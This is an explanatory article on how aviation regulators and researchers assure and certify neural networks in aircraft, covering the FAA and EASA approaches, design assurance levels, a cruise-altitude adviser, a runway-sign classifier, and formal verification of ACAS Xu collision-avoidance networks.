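A reviewer of the landing gear warning can point to the line of code that implements "below 500 feet". If engineers trained a network to give the same warning, the 500-foot limit would be spread across many weights. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, its 2024 plan for approving AI in aircraft, gives the example of a network with thousands of weights that nobody can trace to higher-level requirements. Without those links, developers lose one way to find missing or unwanted functions. The FAA also expects failure analysis, in which engineers list the ways a component can go wrong, to be difficult because they may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

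Structural coverage has a different problem. Every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100 percent coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point this out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. If every trained weight were replaced with a random number, the network would be useless, but the same test would still give 100 percent coverage. Coverage is useful for ordinary code because a mistake can be in a branch that no test has run, but a network runs all its code every time, and its mistakes are wrong responses to particular inputs.

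The requirements are also incomplete. Engineers use a network to recognise runway signs because nobody can write a full rule for what a sign looks like in fog. The training images partly replace the written requirements used in ordinary software, so a gap in the images has much the same effect as a missing requirement.

### Recommended Cruise Level: a network at DAL D

An airplane's best cruising altitude changes during a flight, for example as the plane burns fuel and gets lighter. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, developed a function called Recommended Cruise Level (RCL) that suggests an altitude to the pilots. The conventional algorithm for this needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact neural network instead.

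RCL is at DAL D, the level for minor failures, because it only makes recommendations and the pilots decide whether to follow them. Collins chose it because a low-risk function let the company and the FAA work out what evidence a network needs without exposing passengers to much danger.

The FAA and Collins used the FAA's issue-paper process, which settles how an applicant will show compliance when existing guidance does not fit a project. Collins began with a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. The paper also explained where the training data came from, how Collins selected them, and which tools and settings it used in training. It included test results showing that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording it.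 The method applies to several of the FAA's Technical Standard Orders, which set minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the usual assurance requirements still applied in full to the network, even though it was only one component of a larger program.

The low level made the agreement much easier to reach. At level D, DO-178C doesn't require developers to examine a program's internals, so the FAA didn't have to find a substitute for evidence that developers can't get from a neural network. The task was also unusually easy to check, because engineers can use a conventional algorithm to calculate a good altitude for any input, whereas they can't generate reference answers this way for a network that interprets camera images.

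For later applicants, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model in meetings with industry. It expects each applicant to set requirements based on them and to show that the deployed system meets those requirements. The example questions in the last column are not the FAA's.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible question about an altitude adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data | How far are its suggestions from the reference altitudes? |
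| Behavior | What the model does inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside it | What does it suggest if a pilot enters an impossible weight? |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | How far off will it typically be on new flights? |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is | How likely is a suggestion to be within 1,000 feet of the best altitude? |
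| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | Can a slight change in wind move the suggestion by thousands of feet? |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Do the data include lightly loaded airplanes in strong headwinds? |

### A runway-sign classifier at DAL C

At level C, developers must examine the internals, so a network at this level faces the problems with tracing and coverage. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) still tried to meet level C with a system that finds and reads airport signs in images from an aircraft's camera. It was a research project, and no regulator approved the result.

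They consider three uses for such a system. The version they had already built only shows signs to the pilots, so a failure is minor and level D is enough. If the system sounds a warning or brakes automatically when the airplane is about to cross a holding line without permission, it needs level C. If it guides an airplane that taxis by itself, it needs level B or A, depending on the type of aircraft.

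For level C, the researchers ran two networks in parallel. One was their existing YOLOv2 network, which finds and classifies signs in a single step. They built it in MATLAB and trained it on images from the FlightGear simulator. The other, Faster R-CNN, proposes places where a sign might be and then classifies them. A different person built it in Python, with images from the X-Plane simulator. The requirements also specified that the networks run on different electronic hardware and that separate people verify each one.

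A safety monitor, which is ordinary software, compares the two answers. It lets an answer through only if both networks identify the same sign and put it in roughly the same place. It measures how closely the places match by dividing the area where the two outlines overlap by the total area they cover, which gives 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. The threshold is 0.32, so two outlines of the same size can be half a width apart and still pass, because they share a third of their combined area.

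The researchers also found a way to trace data to requirements. They wrote requirements for the images, covering three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and ranges of distance, height and sideways offset. They then tagged each image with the requirements it met, which makes it possible to see which conditions have few images. For example, only 48 of the 552 images in one set showed snow.

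Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D, leaving out those they thought ordinary methods could handle. They met 14 directly, for example by treating the trained network as the detailed design and testing it against the requirements. Four more concern testing the compiled program, and they covered these by testing the network model itself, since they had not installed it on aircraft hardware. They used the architecture to justify not meeting the other five directly. These include tracing the detailed design to the requirements and measuring statement coverage, the objectives that a network can't meet in any useful way. One of the five, a check on how data and control pass between parts of the code, did not need this justification because they had assigned it to traditional methods in their own analysis, though they did not apply those methods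 in the study.

The researchers argue that a network needs less internal evidence if something else will catch its errors, so they treat each network as a level D component inside a level C system. This works only if the networks seldom make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason for doubt, because separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. Different designs and training images should help, but both networks could still misread a worn sign that neither simulator depicts. The second network's average precision of 100 percent was measured on simulated images, so it is little evidence against this. The researchers also chose the monitor's threshold so that the system would give an answer more than 95 percent of the time, whereas a threshold chosen for safety would be based first on how often wrong answers get through.

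A regulator might not accept the lower level for each network either. EASA does not allow a lower level merely because a network is part of a larger system. The case for a lower level is stronger for the sign classifier because its networks must agree, but someone would have to show how much protection that agreement provides.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA replaces tracing code to requirements with learning assurance, which consists of evidence about data, training and generalisation (how well a network performs on inputs that were not in its training data). Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA's view that the main challenge is to guarantee adequate performance on "unseen operational data". Learning assurance aims to find and correct errors in the learning process, as development assurance does for errors in ordinary design.

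Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft software as a V. They work down one side from the airplane's requirements to the code, then up the other side, testing the parts first and then the whole. Learning assurance adds another V for data and training, which makes a W. The draft standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE uses the same shape.

Work on the added V begins with requirements for the network and its data. Developers define the operational design domain, then state what the data must contain and how complete and accurately labeled they must be. For a sign reader, this means specifying the airports, weather and viewing angles, then checking that the collected images match. A gap in the data can be a safety problem, and the FAA gives the example of a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than for others.

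The developers divide the data into one set for training, one for adjusting the design, and one for testing. The test set must be independent, because if it contains images from the same few seconds of video as the training set, the network may score well on scenes nearly identical to those it was trained on. The developers also record each step so that an investigator can later trace a version of the network to the data and settings that produced it.

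Then they test the trained network and estimate how it will perform on new inputs. EASA's guidance calls for generalisation bounds, which are numerical limits on how much worse the network may do on those inputs than on its own data. The simplest kind is calculated from test results. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent images, the 3/*p* rule from reliability testing gives 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. This holds only if the images resemble those the network will receive in service and are independent of each other, which consecutive video frames are not. Another kind uses the network's complexity and the amount of training data, but for large networks it is often too loose to be useful. EASA's research project on machine learning approval, MLEAP, investigated practical ways to produce these bounds.

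Developers must also show that the network is robust, meaning that small disturbances such as noise don't change its output much and that it behaves acceptably in unusual conditions. A good average score isn't enough to show this, because a network that reads signs could be right on 99 percent of its test images and still fail whenever the sun is low.

The other V covers installing the network on the aircraft. Flight computers have much less capacity than the computers used for training, so engineers may have to convert the network to another programming language or round its weights. Either change can slightly alter the network's answers, so the developers have to show that the conversion did not degrade its behaviour. The draft standard requires this check after integration, because ordinary software tests can confirm that the code runs correctly without revealing that the network differs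 slightly from the one the developers tested. If the maker later changes the flight computer, it has to work out which evidence to produce again.

EASA also wants people to be able to understand the outputs. Engineers and accident investigators need technical explanations and recorded data, while pilots need explanations short enough to use in flight. A heatmap can show which parts of an image influenced the output. EASA expects extra safety measures where nobody can fully explain a network's internal logic.

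### Standards first or applications first

EASA set out what it expected of AI systems in guidance before it approved any. It published AI roadmaps in 2020 and 2023, along with detailed concept papers. EASA describes Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, as a usable set of objectives but not yet definitive guidance. Applicants do not have to wait for binding rules, because EASA can set conditions for individual projects based on the concept papers.

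The FAA started later, in about 2022, and began with products. It applies existing rules where they work, settles the gaps with each applicant in an issue paper, and plans to generalise from the results. Its roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they require equipment to perform its intended function safely however engineers built it. Its detailed software guidance needs additions. AI that keeps learning in flight remains a research topic, because nobody could check each new version before it took effect.

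The FAA's approach keeps the rules close to real engineering problems, and it has produced RCL. But the roadmap acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods deters companies from bringing products to market. EASA's guidance gives companies earlier notice of what they will need, although EASA had little service experience to draw on when writing it. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that EASA's framework would make a first certification possible in 2025, for a system that assists a human operator. Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent AI work included guidance, a proposed regulation and research, but no approved product.

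A company that wants to sell the same equipment in both markets may have to produce two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost would keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They recommend joint pilot projects and a common standard that both authorities recognise, as both already recognise DO-178C.

### A second scale, for authority

EASA also grades AI systems by how much authority they have. Its paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026), sets out four levels. A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or feeding into a decision. A Level 1 system helps a person perceive, analyse or decide. A Level 2 system makes some decisions or takes some actions itself under human oversight. A Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

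The AI level and the assurance level often rise together. As the sign reader went from displaying signs to braking to steering, it gained authority and its failures became more severe. But a display that shows both pilots the wrong altitude can be catastrophic even though it has no authority to act. A small drone, by contrast, may fly itself over empty land where a crash would hurt nobody. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for such small uncrewed aircraft, even for systems whose failure could cause a loss of control.

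Neither scale measures capability. A large language model that suggests radio frequencies to a pilot would be at Level 1, while a tiny network that brakes the airplane by itself would be at Level 2 or 3. The language model can do far more but has less authority on this airplane.

Authority matters because a person who can intervene is a safeguard, and that safeguard disappears as the AI level rises. Hazard classification already rates a failure as less severe when the crew is expected to respond to it, and the 737 MAX crashes showed how badly that expectation can go wrong. EASA now warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

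EASA published Issue 03 of its concept paper as a proposal on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as an extension to Level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. Issue 03 also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the document's opening chapters, explains that Level 3 has two parts. At 3A, a person oversees the system from a distance and can step in when it raises an alert, while at 3B nobody is involved.

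The essay also describes a route for off-the-shelf models, including large language models, that strictly limits how critical their use may be. It quotes EASA as saying that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". EASA's process depends on a stated function and domain, which a system meant to do anything lacks.

### The ceiling at DAL C

EUROCAE and SAE, which have worked together on AI standards since 2019, call their joint standard for machine learning in aviation ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first issue covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a network on labelled examples, and the network must not change in service. It applies up to DAL C and the equivalent levels in air traffic management.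 Developers still begin with a functional hazard assessment, and if the result is level A or B, they can't use the standard.

EASA has a similar limit. It will initially accept only applications whose machine learning components contain no items at level A or B and were trained offline with supervised learning. A network may therefore contribute to a major failure, but not to a hazardous or catastrophic one. The fog-landing classifier described earlier would far exceed this limit, however accurate it was.

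SAE International and EUROCAE say the limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's reasons are limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques, and the limits will be revisited as techniques improve. The committee writing the standard, which includes regulators and works by consensus, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

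The standard, ED-324, is late. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August. At the time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a meeting scheduled for 7 December 2026 and publication now planned for 31 December. Papers on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. Developers can work from the draft, but it may still change.

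Europe's binding rules are also unfinished. In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) describes as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation. It would apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. It covers AI Levels 1 and 2, with supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Comments closed in March 2026. By September, EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. It also had not published the second proposal it planned for 2026, which would write the general requirements into the rules for individual areas of aviation.

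EASA had worried that ED-324 would not be ready in time to support this rulemaking, and the delays make that worry look justified. Regulators normally rely on an industry standard to explain in detail how a company can comply.

### Whether the ceiling is justified

The best reason for the ceiling is that nobody has shown what evidence could replace the missing parts of DO-178C at the top two levels. Rushby and colleagues argue that good development makes ordinary software at those levels likely to have no dangerous faults. That argument is hard to apply to a network that reads images. Its developers usually know that it gets some inputs wrong, because they have measured its error rate, so they would have to show that the rest of the system makes every error harmless or that the errors are extraordinarily rare.

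Testing can't show that failures are this rare. By the 3/*p* rule, a thousand simulators running without a failure could show in under two weeks that major failures are within the permitted rate. For hazardous failures they would need more than three years, and for catastrophic ones more than three centuries. Direct testing stops being practical at roughly level C, which is also where the standard stops, though its committee does not give this as the reason.

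The ceiling also means losing some safety benefits. Bezzecchi and colleagues list uses of machine learning that could prevent deaths, such as finding casualties in bad conditions, detecting unforeseen obstacles and reducing the crew's workload. EASA accepts that some AI applications bring safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. In a NASA presentation, *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, Neogi (2024) argues that the lack of suitable assurance makes development uneconomic and delays adoption in safety-critical systems.

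Suppose an obstacle-avoidance system would prevent one fatal crash in every 10 million flight hours and cause one in every 100 million. It would prevent ten crashes for each one it caused, but the rules would exclude it because it would cause crashes at ten times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. If these numbers are right, excluding it would mean more fatal crashes. But a developer would need about 300 million failure-free hours of testing to show that the system causes crashes that rarely, and an error in that estimate could eliminate the benefit.

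Neural networks can provide some of their safety benefit without exceeding the ceiling on criticality. A network that warns pilots about an obstacle may need only level C or D, while one that steers around it may need A or B. The warning saves fewer lives if pilots respond too slowly, but a false warning is much less dangerous than an unnecessary dive. For functions that have to act by themselves, some companies are looking for other technologies. In Issue 02, EASA observes that some applicants are returning to AI that reasons from explicit knowledge because of aviation's high safety standards.

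The FAA objects more to the draft standard's method than to its ceiling. It thinks ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished model. A team could document its data perfectly, follow every training procedure and still produce a network that fails when the sun is low. The six characteristics are meant to test the model itself. In reply, SAE and EUROCAE describe the draft as performance-based, with system-level requirements for performance and data quality as well as process. Measurements of the finished model seem the better evidence at levels C and D, where enough testing is possible. At levels A and B, enough testing isn't possible, so there must also be some other reason to trust the network.

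The FAA plans to gain experience with low-risk functions, experimental aircraft and small drones, then gradually raise the permitted level of criticality. This experience can show whether the data requirements catch real gaps and whether networks behave in service as they did in tests. It won't supply the missing evidence by itself, because a million good altitude suggestions give little information about a network that lands the airplane. A more direct possibility is to prove that a network can't give certain dangerous outputs for any input in a stated range, as researchers have done for small collision-avoidance networks.

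## Proving properties of a collision-avoidance neural network

Some of the best-known proofs about neural networks concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its networks are small, take few inputs, and approximate a table that already contains the right answers. Few useful networks are easier to verify, so the proofs give a good idea of what formal verification can achieve under favourable conditions.

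### A table too large for the aircraft

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and advises them to climb or descend. For its planned successor, ACAS X, engineers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, which specifies how likely each action is to lead to each possible next situation. They used this model to score every possible advisory in every situation in advance. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score. ACAS Xa gives vertical advisories, and ACAS Xu adds horizontal ones.

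These scores take up too much memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeds 2 GB. An aircraft would need at least 4 GiB of memory to use it, and a recent flight management computer has 512 MB.

Neural networks can store an approximation of the table in much less space. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 networks that together take less than 3 MB. Each handles a different combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right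 at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn either way at 3 degrees per second.

A wrong advisory could turn the aircraft towards the intruder. If the hazard assessment classes that failure as catastrophic, the function belongs at DAL A, two levels above the highest level the draft aviation standard allows. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if all of them had gone well, the 3/*p* rule would show only that fewer than about two encounters in a million go wrong, which is far from enough for DAL A.

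### How a solver proves a property

A neuron in one of these networks multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and applies a function called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). ReLU(*z*) equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Engineers call the neuron active in the first case and inactive in the second.

Suppose engineers want to prove that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and directly ahead. A solver does this by searching for an exception:

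1. It writes the range of inputs as inequalities, for example that the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
2. It adds the opposite of the property, that "clear of conflict" has the best score.
3. It adds an equation for each weighted sum and each ReLU in the network.
4. It looks for numbers that satisfy all of these at once.

If no such numbers exist, the property holds for every input in the range. If they do exist, they provide a counterexample, which engineers can check by running the network on that input.

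The weighted sums are easy to handle, because computers have fast methods for solving large sets of linear equations and inequalities. The ReLUs cause the difficulty, since each has a bend at zero. A tiny network with one input *x* between −1 and 1 illustrates this. It has two neurons, and its output is

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

The property to prove is that *y* is never more than 1. The method that needs the least computation is to work out the range of each neuron separately. ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) each lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This is true but doesn't prove the property. The method doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same *x*, which would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time for *y* to reach 2.

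The solver can instead split each ReLU into its two cases, which removes the bends:

| ReLU(*x*) | ReLU(−*x*) | Possible *x* | Output | Largest *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | *y* = *x* | 1 |
| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | *y* = −*x* | 1 |
| active | active | only 0 | *y* = 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | only 0 | *y* = 0 | 0 |

No case allows *y* to exceed 1, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many values of *x* in the range.

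Two neurons gave four cases, and each further neuron can double the number. A network with 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. They showed that any puzzle of a standard, notoriously hard kind can be encoded in a network, so a method that verified every network quickly would also solve those puzzles quickly.

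In practice, solvers can skip most of the cases. If a neuron's weighted sum stays between 2 and 5 over the whole input range, the neuron is always active and doesn't need splitting. Each split also narrows the ranges of later neurons, which often fixes many of them as active or inactive.

Better bounds help too. When *z* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the line (*z* + 1)/2, which joins its two end points. In the example, this means ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. When the solver adds these bounds, the *x* terms cancel and leave *y* ≤ 1, which proves the property without splitting. In larger networks, such bounds are usually too loose to prove a property on their own, so a solver has to combine them with splitting.

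### Reluplex and the first ten properties

Before 2017, specialised tools could handle networks with only about 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues wrote a solver called Reluplex and applied it to the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each of which has 300 ReLUs. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear problems, by temporarily letting a ReLU's output differ from the value its input requires. It then repairs the mismatch, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. After it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

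The researchers defined ten properties and checked some on most of the networks and others on only one:

| Property | Situation and required behaviour | Held | Failed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
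| 3 and 4 | Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | Consistent advice in a region, such as "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

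Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. The checks of property 1 alone took about 110 hours of computing.

The two properties failed for different reasons. For property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network's output differed from the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the researchers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so if they have just advised a turn, they may keep advising it even when the intruder is far away. The solver had correctly shown that 35 networks broke the requirement, but the requirement itself was wrong, which is a validation problem that a better solver would not have fixed.

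Reluplex also had a technical weakness, because it saved time by using ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds its results. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. DO-333 requires a sound method, so a developer who wanted to use these results for certification would first have had to show that rounding couldn't make them wrong.

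### What solvers can do now

Solvers have improved much since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and a main set of 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, by proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It uses a graphics processor to calculate straight-line bounds like those in the example, and splits neurons when the bounds aren't tight enough.

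The competition still includes the ACAS Xu properties, and tools now check the first four on all 45 networks. Three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. α,β-CROWN solved many of the problems in about two seconds each.

Its results on other kinds of network were more mixed:

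| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems. Some of these involve changing a single pixel, which probably leaves most of the neurons in the same state. Transformers contain multiplications and other curved functions that straight lines approximate less well. The transformer set also excludes examples that a simple method could easily prove, so the share solved, 62 percent, would have been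 higher on an ordinary selection of images.

The competition's organisers check a reported counterexample by running the network on it and seeing whether the property fails, but a reported proof is harder to check. In the transformer set, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's answers may have been correct, but the designers had removed nearly every example with a known counterexample, so a tool that always answered "the property holds" would have scored just as well. Elsewhere in the competition, the organisers penalised ACT for ten wrong or unsupported answers, NeuralSAT for 94 and α,β-CROWN for one.

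This matters because developers who rely on a tool's proofs for certification must qualify it under DO-330. The runner-up, Vibecheck, makes the problem more pressing. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months, mostly by having an AI coding assistant write the program. It solved 3,108 problems without a penalty, but a good competition record does not qualify a tool. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to output each proof in a form that another program can check. Engineers would then need to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the solver.

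Rounding is also a problem, because many solvers use exact arithmetic while the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, and different computers may round differently. An output very close to the limit can therefore satisfy the property in the proof but violate it on the aircraft. Engineers can require a small margin, for example by proving that *y* stays below 0.99 when the real limit is 1.

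### Safety Nets: correcting the network with a list

A network that has all ten properties may still disagree with the table in situations that none of them covers. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) address this with a Safety Net, in which a network reproduces most of the table and a stored list corrects the network's mistakes.

To build the list, engineers run the trained network on every point in the table and record each point where its advisory is wrong, along with the correct advisory. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest point in the table. If that point is on the list, the system uses the stored advisory, and otherwise it runs the network. The system therefore gives the correct advisory at every point in the table even if the network is bad, but a worse network needs a longer list.

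Unusually, the developers train and test the network on the whole table, with no independent test set, because it only has to memorise the table. For the points in the table, the generalisation bound that EASA asks for is zero errors.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems based on early versions of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa:

| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
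|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Agreement before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Agreement after correction | 100% | 100% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

HCAS is about 860 times smaller than the 4 GiB that ACAS X requires, and VCAS is about 18 times smaller, so both would fit in a 512 MB flight computer. Both also run in well under a thousandth of a second on a workstation, while ACAS X needs only one advisory per second.

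These ratios are misleading, however, because HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than ACAS X and never needed 4 GiB. Their points form a regular grid, so a program can find any point from its coordinates and store only one byte per point, for the best advisory. A plain table would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets that replace them. A table with every advisory's score would be larger than the Safety Nets, but the Safety Nets don't store the scores either. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact list would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, somewhat smaller than the plain table.

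The method could save more memory at full scale. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, while the real standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points, compared with 53,792 for one HCAS network. They caution that a full-scale Safety Net would be considerably larger than theirs, and they don't offer their figures as an estimate of its size. They have demonstrated exact correction, which works at any size but may need a very long list.

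### Between the grid points

The 100 percent agreement applies only at the points in the table, and real aircraft fly between them. At long range, the HCAS grid has points at 40,000, 48,000 and 56,000 feet, so the system treats an intruder at 45,000 feet as if it were at 48,000. Directions are 9 degrees apart, so rounding the direction of an intruder 13,000 feet away can shift its apparent position sideways by about 1,000 feet.

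Because the Safety Net always rounds to the nearest grid point, engineers know exactly which advisory it gives between points, but not whether that advisory is right. The original table-based systems interpolate, blending the scores of neighbouring points, which can produce different advice. Suppose a left turn scores 9 higher than a right turn at one grid point and 1 lower at the next. Interpolation changes the advice from left to right nine-tenths of the way across, while rounding changes it halfway. The two systems therefore give different advice over 40 percent of the distance between the grid points, even though they give the same advice at both.

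A finer grid would reduce the difference but make the table larger. Another solution is to prove that the network agrees with the table over whole regions. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net by Mathieu Damour and others, who divided the space of situations into 304,000 boxes. For each box, a solver tried to prove that every advisory the network could give inside it was consistent with the table. Such a proof covers every point in the box, including those between grid points. If the solver couldn't prove this, the box went on the list. However, the researchers checked only one time to closest approach and one pair of speeds, and their networks took up 122 to 218 MB.

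### From correct advice to a safe encounter

Proving a property of the network, proving that it agrees with the table, and proving that aircraft using it won't collide are three different tasks. A network can satisfy all ten properties and still disagree with the table on inputs the properties don't cover. It can also disagree with the table without causing a collision, for example by advising a left turn where the table advises a right turn and both are safe.

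Perfect agreement with the table also doesn't guarantee that aircraft won't collide. The engineers who calculated the table balanced the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts, using assumed probabilities for how aircraft move. If an intruder behaves in a way they assumed was very unlikely, following the table exactly may not prevent a collision. Katz and colleagues list proving that the advice prevents collisions as future work.

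To prove that aircraft won't collide, researchers have to model how the aircraft move as well as what the network advises. This is called closed-loop verification because each advisory changes the aircraft's position, which changes the network's next input. Researchers start with a set of possible positions and speeds, and a solver finds every advisory the network could give in that set. They then use the equations of motion, with assumed limits on how sharply each aircraft can turn or climb, to calculate the set of positions and speeds the aircraft could reach a moment later. They repeat this until the aircraft have passed each other. If none of the sets includes a collision, no encounter that starts in the first set can end in one.

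Each step usually overestimates the set of reachable positions to keep the calculation manageable, and the overestimates accumulate. After many steps, the set may include collisions that could never happen. Researchers can reduce the overestimate by dividing the starting set into smaller pieces, but this requires many more calculations.

Christensen and colleagues credit Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer with early closed-loop proofs for HCAS and VCAS in 2019. They also cite a 2023 comparison of methods for air-to-air collision avoidance, which concluded that no existing tool could both settle every case and handle large problems.

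Some researchers look for a set of safe states that the system can never leave, instead of following an encounter step by step. If a solver proves that every state in the set leads to another state in the set, that proof about a single step covers every later step. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this type, with two to six variables describing the state. Three tools solved them all, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

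In another set of problems, tools had to prove the stability of a controller for a small drone, and α,β-CROWN solved all 80. But the designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a neural network trained to approximate them, because this was easier to verify. The results therefore apply to a drone that moves exactly as that network predicts, and someone still has to show that the real drone's motion is close enough to those predictions.

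Every closed-loop proof depends on such assumptions. Christensen and colleagues assume that both aircraft broadcast their positions and that a pilot checks whether an advisory is safe before following it. A proof that leaves out late pilot responses and position errors does not cover what happens when they occur, a weakness shared by Boeing's analysis of MCAS.

### Why a camera is harder

An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, and each HCAS network has three, so a computer can check every point on a reasonable grid. Even a network that takes a 52-by-52-pixel colour image, as in one of the competition's object-detection problems, has 8,112 inputs. With 256 brightness levels for each input, the number of possible images has about 19,500 digits. This makes verification harder but not impossible, because solvers don't have to check images one at a time.

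The lack of a specification is a more fundamental obstacle. The ACAS X table gives the right advisory for every point because engineers calculated the answers before anyone trained a network. The network only saves memory, just as the network in Collins's cruise-altitude adviser only saves computation. Engineers have no such table for pedestrians or runway signs, and no rule that could produce one.

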